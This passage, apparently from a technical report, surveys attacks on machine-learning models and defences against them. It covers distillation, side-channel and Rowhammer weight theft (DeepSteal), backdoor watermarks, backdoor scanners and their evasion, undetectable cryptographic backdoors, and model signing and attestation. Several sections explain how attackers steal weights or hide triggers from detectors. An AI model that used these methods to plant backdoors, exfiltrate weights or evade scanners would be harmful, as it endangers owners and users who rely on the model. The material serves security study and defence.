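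Three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, went further than the companies. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of the firms' model development.

The advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Either those entries refer to a later period and later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they are mistakes.

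The companies can count queries on their own systems, so their traffic figures are probably accurate, but they don't show how much of a rival's ability came from that traffic. The accusers also have an interest in the answer. In its February statement, Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' output.

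### Leaks from the hardware

Someone near the machine, or running a program on it, can get information that the service never sends to its customers. Potluri and Koushanfar found that 54% of the work they surveyed on hardware attacks and defences concerned side channels, which are physical or timing effects that reveal what a chip is computing.

Timing can reveal a network's architecture, since larger layers take longer. Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions can also reveal its weights, because both depend on the numbers a chip is processing. In a typical power attack, the attacker feeds in known inputs and records the power used while the chip multiplies each one by a secret weight. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the power would vary from input to input. The value whose predictions best fit the recording is probably the right one, and the attacker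 moves on to the next weight.

This works best on a chip that does one multiplication at a time. Large accelerators do thousands at once, so their effects on the power draw overlap. About 64% of the work that Potluri and Koushanfar surveyed concerned serial hardware, but most commercial neural network hardware runs in parallel, so the published success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack works on data-centre chips.

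A hardware trojan can let an attacker read a model's weights one at a time from the chip's power consumption. In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues designed one for an experimental kind of accelerator that stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage applied to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the weight, and a converter turns the total current from a column of cells into a number. When an input image contains a particular pattern of pixels, the trojan switches off every converter but one and leaves that one processing the current from a single cell. The attacker records the chip's power consumption, compares it with a library of reference recordings to find the weight, then repeats the process for the next cell.

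In simulation, the attack recovered over 90% of the weights of a small digit-recognition model. The trigger resembles that of a backdoor, but it makes the chip leak the model instead of giving the attacker's chosen answer. Encrypting the stored weights wouldn't prevent the leak, because the chip must hold at least one layer unencrypted while it computes.

### DeepSteal

Rowhammer lets an attacker read weights without probes or an altered chip. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used it to copy image classifiers from a shared computer. The attacker flips only bits in their own memory and infers bits of the victim's weights from which ones flip, whereas TBT, the earlier backdoor that took 84 bit flips, changes the victim's weights.

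The method works because a weak cell flips most easily when the cells directly above and below it both hold the opposite value. The attacker puts a 0 in a weak cell in their own memory and a 1 in the cell below it, then arranges for a page of the victim's weights to sit in the row above. If hammering the two outer rows flips the middle bit to 1, the victim's bit is a 1; otherwise, it is probably a 0. The attacker can hammer the victim's row without permission to read the victim's page because each row holds more than one page, and another page in that row belongs to the attacker.

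Weak cells are rare, so the attacker has to keep moving the victim's weights. The attack program fills the memory until the operating system moves the weights to disk. The program then frees chosen pages in a chosen order, and the weights return to those pages the next time the model runs. Each round takes about four minutes if the attacker focuses on the top bit of each weight.

The victim models stored their weights as 8-bit integers, in which the top bit determines the sign. After 4,000 rounds on ResNet-18, the attacker had recovered about 90% of the top bits and the complete value of 55% to 63% of the weights in each layer. The attacker estimates the remaining bits by training a copy of the model. If the attacker knows only that a weight's top bit is 1, the weight must lie between −128 and −1, and a penalty in the loss pulls the copy's weight towards the middle of that range. If the attacker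 also knows that the second bit is 0, the range shrinks to −128 to −65. Rakin and colleagues trained the copy on about 8% of the victim's training data, without using any of the victim model's outputs.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column gives the victim model's accuracy on adversarial examples made using the copy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

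| What the attacker knows | Days | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with victim | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | – | 72.7 | 73.6 | 62.6 |
| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 54.8 |
| Top bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 12.5 |
| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 1.9 |
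| Every weight | – | 93.2 | 100 | 0.0 |

The copy still disagrees with the victim on nearly one image in ten, but it is almost as good as the real weights for designing adversarial examples. This varies between networks, and a copy's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for attacking the original. On German traffic signs, the copy was 99.6% accurate, slightly better than the victim, yet the victim still correctly classified 43.5% of the adversarial images designed with the copy, compared with 4.3% of those designed with the real weights.

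DeepSteal is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must know the architecture, share a processor core with the victim and keep hammering for days. The test machine used DDR3 memory, already an old type in 2021. But the attack doesn't change the victim's weights, so a hash of the weights in memory would match throughout.

### Theft and tampering compared

Both kinds of attack can exploit the same weakness in a memory chip, but they differ in almost every way that matters to an owner or user.

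| | Extraction | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Answers to many queries, or a way to observe the hardware | Influence over the training, the weights or the chip |
| What changes | Nothing in the victim's model | The weights, or the chip that uses them |
| Who is harmed | The owner, and people whose data the model reveals | Users, and anyone affected by the answers |
| What evidence remains | Query logs, accounts and payments, or often nothing if the leak was physical | Altered data, weights or circuits, unless a restart erases them |
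| What helps | Query limits, monitoring, encryption, isolation from other users | Trusted suppliers, hashes and signatures, inspection of weights and chips |

An owner can undo some tampering, for instance by reloading clean weights after a bit-flip attack, but can't recall a stolen copy of a model. However, a backdoor can harm people who have never heard of the model, such as a passenger in a car that misreads a stop sign.

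Encryption keeps a model's weights confidential, but it doesn't remove a backdoor already in them. Suppose a hospital buys a model that the supplier backdoored in training, and encrypts it on disk and in memory. Each time the model runs, the chip decrypts the same backdoored weights, and the trigger still works. Encryption also hinders some later tampering. With common methods, flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole block of data after decryption, so a Rowhammer attacker could damage the model but couldn't set a chosen weight to a useful value.

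Hashes have the opposite limitation. They can reveal that someone has changed a file and are useless against someone who only reads it.

### Using a stolen model to plant a backdoor

The bit-flip attacks require knowing the victim model's weights, which an attacker can't download if the model is private. But an attacker who can hammer the machine's memory could in principle use DeepSteal's method to read the weights first, then flip bits in them.

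A partial copy may not be enough for an attack like OneFlip. The attacker has to know one weight exactly, which DeepSteal could often provide, but also has to design a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding into that weight. Rakin and colleagues tested their copies with adversarial examples, which only need to move an image just across the border between two classes. A trigger has to work on many different images, so errors in the copy could matter more.

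Distillation is even less suitable for these attacks, which require the target model's actual weights. A rival model trained on Claude's answers has its own architecture, and an attacker can't use its weights to work out which bit to flip in Claude's or which weights a trojan should swap.

### Backdoors as watermarks

A model's owner can also use a backdoor to detect theft. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018) proposes that owners train their models to give secret, randomly chosen labels to a set of abstract images. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it those images and compares its answers with the secret labels.

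With 100 images and ten classes, an unrelated model would match about ten of the secret labels by chance. A match on 90 would be overwhelming evidence of copying. The owner has to commit to the images and labels cryptographically in advance, because anyone can search a finished model for images it labels oddly and claim to have planted them.

Here the persistence of backdoors helps the owner, who wants the hidden behaviour to survive fine-tuning, as it did in Adi and colleagues' tests.

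Shafieinejad and colleagues (2019) attacked such watermarks in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. A thief who had the weights could remove the watermark without knowing the secret images. A thief who had only query access could label public images with the watermarked model and train a new network on them. The new network learned the task but not the watermark, even though the thief saw only the predicted classes, not their probabilities.

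### Whether a copy inherits the backdoor

That result also applies to a malicious backdoor. In the single-layer digit reader, the backdoor is a weight of 15 from a corner pixel to the class "0". If a thief trains a copy on the reader's answers to ordinary digits, training never changes that pixel's weight, because the pixel is dark in every image. The thief gets an accurate digit reader without the backdoor.

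A thief who solves equations instead, as Tramèr and colleagues did, sends inputs with random pixel values. Many of these turn on the corner pixel, so the solution includes the weight of 15. Whether a thief who queries the model also steals the backdoor therefore depends on the queries. An attacker who copies the file of weights always gets it. The thief can't tell whether a copy has the backdoor by checking that it agrees with the original on ordinary inputs, because those inputs, like the ones in a held-out test, don't contain the trigger.

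Owners who want their watermark to carry over to copies have to tie it to the model's main task. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained networks to process watermarked and ordinary inputs with the same neurons, so that a copy which learns the task also learns the watermark. An owner could then claim a stolen copy with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries. The watermark reduced the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. A malicious trainer could presumably use the same technique to make a backdoor spread to copies.

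In language models, whether the copy inherits the backdoor probably depends largely on how common the trigger is. A rare string will almost never appear in a thief's prompts, so the copy would have no examples to learn from. Hu and colleagues' other trigger, a file path containing a company's name, could easily appear among millions of programming requests. The victim model would answer those requests with the malicious command, and the thief would add the answers to the copy's training data.

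Owners can also, in effect, poison a thief's training data. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, to reduce what the distillers gain. The advisory notes that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. If a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer will pay for deliberately worsened answers and have no easy way to tell.

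## Checking a model for backdoors and tampering

Someone who relies on a model may want to check whether it contains a backdoor and whether the model now running is the one they approved. Passing one check is no evidence that the model would pass the other. A model can run exactly as approved and still contain a backdoor that a dishonest trainer put there, and a bit flip can add a backdoor to a clean model after approval.

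### Neural Cleanse

The best-known early scanner for backdoors is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It looks for a class that the model will assign to any image once an unusually small pattern is added. A single pattern that makes a digit classifier read every image as a "0" normally has to be large, because it must override the shapes of nine other digits, but a small mark in the corner is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for "0".

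For each class *t*, the scanner takes some clean images *xᵢ* and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search minimises

*Σᵢ L(F((1 − m)xᵢ + mΔ), t) + λ|m|*

The first part is low when the pattern makes the model classify every image as *t*. The second part grows with the size of the mask, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patterns.

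Suppose a digit reader's ten classes need patterns of 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 95 and 101 pixels, and the 12 belongs to class "0". To decide whether 12 is unusually small, the scanner computes an anomaly index. *BELT* (2023), which presents a way for old attacks to evade such scanners, gives it as

*index = |smallest size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)*

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Here the median is 82 and the MAD is 8, so the index is 70 / 11.9, or about 5.9. The scanner reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2. (The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.)

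The defender can then try to remove the backdoor by adding the recovered pattern to clean images and fine-tuning the network on these images with their correct labels, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains.

Neural Cleanse is now mainly of historical interest, because attackers can easily violate its assumption that triggers are small. If the smallest pattern in the example covered 62 pixels instead of 12, the index would be only 1.7. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 1.32 for a clean one, so no threshold could have separated the clean network from both backdoored ones.

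Clean classes can also have small patterns of their own. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the pattern the scanner found for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also stop at a larger pattern and miss the smaller one the attacker used.

Some backdoors aren't active when the scanner runs. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes networks whose backdoor appears only after the user compresses them, for instance by quantization. Neural Cleanse did worse on these than on ordinary backdoors in all 36 settings tested, and even where it gave a useful warning, it failed to identify the attacker's target class. Users of such a network would have to scan the compressed version they run.

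### Poisoned examples and dormant neurons

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples instead. Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method for this in 2018, called spectral signatures. It relies on the fact that a stamped 7 labelled "0" usually produces different values inside the network than a genuine 0 does.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For every example labelled "0", they record the values in one of the last layers, subtract the average and find the direction in which the examples vary most. The examples furthest from the average in that direction are suspected of being poisoned, so the defender removes them and trains again. For example, if 95 genuine examples lie at 0 along that direction and five poisoned ones lie at 10, the average is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.25 for the genuine examples and 90.25 for the poisoned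 ones.

This method fails if the poisoned examples are too few or too similar to the others to determine the main direction. It also needs the training data, so someone who downloads only the finished model can't use it, and it can't find backdoors that an attacker wrote into the weights after training.

Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's Fine-Pruning, also from 2018, modifies the network itself. BadNets had shown that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The defender therefore runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

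The defense's inventors already knew that an attacker could get around the pruning step by removing the idle neurons first, training the backdoor into the others and then putting the idle ones back. The same neurons then handle both the trigger and ordinary images, so pruning them damages the network. They added fine-tuning to counter this attack, but it leaves many backdoors working, including most of those that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand.

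Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that fine-tuning can fail completely to remove a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten to compute the same function but with every slope of the loss equal to zero, so gradient descent cannot change it. The rewritten network has one extra layer, which a customer who specified the architecture would notice but someone who downloaded the model might not.

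### The TrojAI competitions

The inventors of a backdoor scanner usually test it on backdoors they made themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2020, gave competing teams a harder test. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, kept the test models on its own servers and ran the teams' detectors on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

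The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The false-alarm rate depends on the score at which the user raises an alarm, so an AUC doesn't correspond to a single false-alarm rate.

Most teams used one of two methods. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, works backwards from the model to a likely trigger. Weight analysis computes statistics of the weights, such as their averages and the singular values of the weight matrices, and trains a classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report these AUCs for rounds in which teams tried both methods.

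| Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it worked worse on larger models, which have more weights in which to hide a backdoor. Detection was much easier if the attacker had fine-tuned a public model, because a team could subtract the original weights and examine the difference. NIST therefore trained models from scratch where it could.

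In the round on language models, the best detectors scored a perfect 1.00. One was BAIT, from a team led by Purdue University. It searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model has learned to write "Click this link for more information" after the trigger. Training has made each word of that sentence a strong cue for the next, so the model tends to complete the sentence when given only "Click", even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

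The perfect scores depended on strong backdoors, and the official test included only those with an attack success rate above 95%. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

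BAIT can also miss backdoors with unusual triggers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length, whatever the words are. In a test with this backdoor, BAIT flagged none of the models, clean or backdoored.

False alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can find that shortcut and report it as a trigger. The detectors also tended to overfit to the details of each round. Changes in training settings, such as the step size, could make them less accurate even when they worked well on a new architecture.

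### Scanners for language models in 2026

TrojAI did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters. The scanner Microsoft released in February 2026 was tested on models with up to 14 billion. It needs the model's weights, but no training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

The scanner first gets the model to reveal some of its training data. Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well, and often reproduce parts of them when the prompt consists only of the markers that normally begin a chat. The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in this text and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. The fragment need not be the whole trigger, because Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often activate a backdoor.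 (Souly and colleagues' German backdoor was less tolerant, and rarely responded to similar strings.)

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had backdoors with a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also tested the scanner on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output differs each time. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six.

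Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters because most models on a public platform are presumably clean. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about nine of them and about 500 clean models.

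Microsoft's method also relies on the trigger being a phrase the model can leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are harder to extract.

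BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both have to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read triggers from the weights alone. The defender needs the original public model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect model's weights act on that token, then compares the result with the same measurement on the clean versions. This comparison is necessary because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the task.

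In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, but rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false positives without losing any detections.

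Khilar then built attackers who knew how the scanner worked. One added the scanner's measurement to the training loss as a penalty, so that training hid the trigger while installing the backdoor. The scanner recovered none of these triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy was unchanged. Another attacker left the early layers, where the scanner looks, untrained and added random changes of a normal size to them. This also hid the trigger without weakening the attack.

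Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find the anomalous weights in edits such as Lazarus, which change only a few neurons. One agent found them in Dabholkar and colleagues' edits.

### Watching for the trigger and repairing the model

Defenders can also monitor a model's internal values while it runs. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect when a backdoor was active. The probes were almost perfect (an average AUC of 0.998) when the attacker's output came right after the trigger, but the average was 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later in the text. However, the researchers trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites more encouraging work in which probes trained on generic sentence pairs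 without the trigger reached over 99% on sleeper agents built for research.

Detecting a backdoor's trigger isn't enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the output language. Suppressing other features later in the computation stopped the switch.

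TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

*fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before*

ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that lowers it from 100% to 20% while accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the evaluators measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

In late 2024, the best repair on the language-model leaderboard shown by Reese and colleagues scored 0.52. Another submission weakened the backdoors but made the models useless, reducing their MMLU score to 25%, the same as random guessing with four options. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem.

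Reported results for later methods are much better. *BackFlush* (2026) reduced attack success rates from between 95% and 99% to below 1%, for triggers including typing errors, repeated words and phrases, and the models still wrote fluently. In its test for backdoors, the defender tries to add a new one. A model that already has a backdoor learns another more easily, so its loss starts lower. The method's inventors ran these tests on backdoors they chose, so the results aren't directly comparable with TrojAI's scores on hidden models.

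### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that no backdoor scanner can work on every model if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, without the bank ever finding out.

They proved two results, which differ in what the bank can examine. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The company adds a circuit that treats part of every application as a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. If the signature is valid, the circuit reverses the decision. Nobody without the key can find an application on which the altered classifier differs from the original, however many they try.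 The method works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But a bank that inspects the network might well see the added circuit.

In the second result, the bank can also examine every weight and all the training data. The proof covers a particular kind of network with one hidden layer:

*h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))*

An output of +1 means "approve" and −1 means "refuse". The training procedure draws the numbers in each list *gᵢ* at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights *wᵢ*.

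A dishonest company follows the same procedure but draws the lists *gᵢ* from a slightly different distribution. It chooses a secret list *s* such that *gᵢ · s* is always close to a whole number plus one half. To change a decision, it adds *s* to the application. This shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore reverses the decision. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81.

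Finding *s* from the lists, or even telling that it exists, is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. If those problems are hard, no efficient test, existing or future, can distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor noticeably better than guessing, even if the company reveals the random numbers it used. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

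The theorem shows that no efficient test can detect the backdoor in some networks of this type, so no efficient scanner can always be right. It does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Large networks don't keep their first layer random, as these do, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor could survive further training. Another practical weakness is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can obtain *s* by subtracting one from the other.

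Later work extends the theory towards the networks people use. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) cover a large class of deep networks. Their backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. However, their backdoor differs from earlier ones because it lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) goes further and plants a hidden signal in modern networks, but the original proofs don't apply to it, and its claim that no practical test will find the signal is a conjecture.

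All these attackers choose the random numbers or weights themselves. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can only poison training data is more limited. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a network to recognise a secret kind of trigger, a defender who obtains 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a network that recognises it too. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the attacker's network.

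Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs labelled examples, perhaps from investigating an attack that has already happened. The proof doesn't offer a way to detect whether a model has a backdoor.

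### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct answer to every question *x* is 3*x*, and a model almost always gives it, but an attacker has made the model answer 0 when *x* is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 12, and ask the model about 19 (7 + 12) and 12 instead. The model answers 57 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The backdoor never activates because the model never receives the input 7. The user can repeat this with other random numbers to guard against ordinary mistakes.

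The method works because the attacker can't corrupt many inputs without lowering the model's measured accuracy, and the user queries the model only on inputs that look random. But the user has to know how the correct answers for different inputs are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or one of several other simple kinds of function. Nobody knows a similar rule relating photographs of stop signs, so the method is so far only a promising idea for image classifiers and language models.

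The 2022 paper considers a more general defence, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This cancels a backdoor if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. But a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a larger trigger. A Post-it note on a stop sign is a large change, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide much of the sign.

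The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. To rule out the cosine backdoor, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the bank could supply itself. Such a proof takes far more computation to produce than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

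### Hashes and signatures

Verifying that a file has not changed is much easier than verifying that it was harmless to begin with. A large model usually consists of many files. Signing software computes a hash of each one and lists the files and hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. If someone changes a file, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

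An attacker who can replace the files might be able to replace the manifest too. The publisher therefore signs the manifest with a private key that only they have, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, a free signing service, can link a signature to an online identity, so publishers don't have to look after a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how users state whose signature they expect when they check a model. They need to do this because an attacker can also produce a valid signature in their own name.

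Gu and colleagues called for signed models in 2017, when most entries in the Caffe Model Zoo lacked even a hash. A common standard came eight years later, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a format developed by an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with contributors from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

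Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it has built signing into Kaggle, Google's platform where anyone can share models. These steps are useful, but they don't show how many models on such platforms are signed or how many users check the signatures.

A valid signature shows who issued a model but doesn't show that the model is harmless. The dishonest trainer in BadNets could validly sign the backdoored network. An honest company could also unknowingly sign a compromised model if its training data contained poisoned documents or an intruder edited the weights before signing. The signature still helps after the problem is discovered, because it identifies a publisher whom users can hold responsible or stop trusting.

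Users often quantize a model to make it smaller. This changes every file, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new version. Whoever converts the model has to check the original, convert it on a trusted machine and sign the result.

### Checking weights in memory

A signature check ends when the model loads, so to detect later changes, the operator has to hash the weights in memory repeatedly and compare each hash with the approved value. At the speed of Wang, Roy and Fei's check, a full pass over a language model with 16 gigabytes of weights is too slow to run before every request.

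The operator can instead spread the check over many requests. If the software divides the weights into 1,000 blocks and checks one block after each request, each check takes about 0.13 seconds. A changed weight then goes unnoticed for up to 1,000 requests, or 500 on average. Checking more of the weights after each request detects changes sooner but slows the service, and some requests will still usually reach the altered model before the alarm.

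A simple checksum, such as the sum of the weights in a block, would be faster to compute than a cryptographic hash. But an attacker who knows the method could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. A cryptographic hash would detect this change as long as the attacker can't alter the approved value or the program that makes the comparison.

That condition holds for a Rowhammer attacker who can flip only a few bits. It may not hold for the attacker in Eclypsium's demonstration, who controls a privileged part of the computer and could make the check report success every time. Memory error correction also helps only against the Rowhammer attacker.

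### Attestation on graphics processors

If the operator's own computer might be compromised, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and attestation gets it from the chip. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. At startup, the chip records hashes of the firmware and other software that the machine loads. A user then sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes. The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report from before the machine was compromised.

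The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. If they match, the user can release the key that decrypts the model's weights, so the model runs only on a machine that has passed the check.

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program from the machine's other software, including the operating system, and from the cloud company's staff. Intel and AMD sell server processors that do this, and Nvidia added it to its GPUs with the H100. The protected program on the main processor exchanges encrypted data with the GPU, and other software can't write to the GPU's protected memory. This would stop many of the changes that Eclypsium warns about.

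The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, not the model. To provide evidence about the weights, the protected program has to hash them as it loads them and include the hash in its own report. The hash shows only what the weights were when they were loaded.

Researchers have broken these protections when they had physical access to the machine. BadRAM, published in December 2024, used about $10 worth of equipment to alter the small chip that stores a memory module's size. The processor then treated two addresses as different when they led to the same memory, so the attackers could make a tampered AMD system pass attestation. AMD issued a firmware update to prevent this.

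In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described a more serious attack, TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret attestation keys from Intel machines. Someone with such a key can produce valid reports for an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, because the user depends on the main processor's report to know which program is controlling the GPU.

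Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks like this, which is reasonable if the threat is another customer or a remote intruder. But one purpose of confidential computing is to let customers use a cloud company without trusting it, and the company's staff can open the servers.

Attestation also relies on the chip not having been tampered with. A chip with a hardware trojan still has its genuine key and can accurately report the correct firmware and weights, then use different weights when it computes the answer.

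### Which check covers which attack

The table shows what each check can detect or prevent if the attacker interferes at only one point.

| Check | Training data | Weight file | Memory | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out inputs | Rarely | Rarely | Only if accuracy falls | Rarely |
| Searching the training data for outliers | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Scanning the model for a trigger or unusual weights | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if it scans the running copy | Only if the scan runs on that chip |
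| Hash or signature of the files | No | Yes, if the change came after signing | No | No |
| Repeated hashing of weights in memory | No | Yes, if the approved hash predates the change | Yes, at the next check | No |
| Attestation with confidential computing | No | Yes, if the report includes a hash of the weights | Blocks writes by other software, but misses later bit flips | No |
| Memory error correction | No | No | Repairs single bit flips | No |
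| Inspecting sample chips under a microscope | No | No | No | Often, if the layout is clean |
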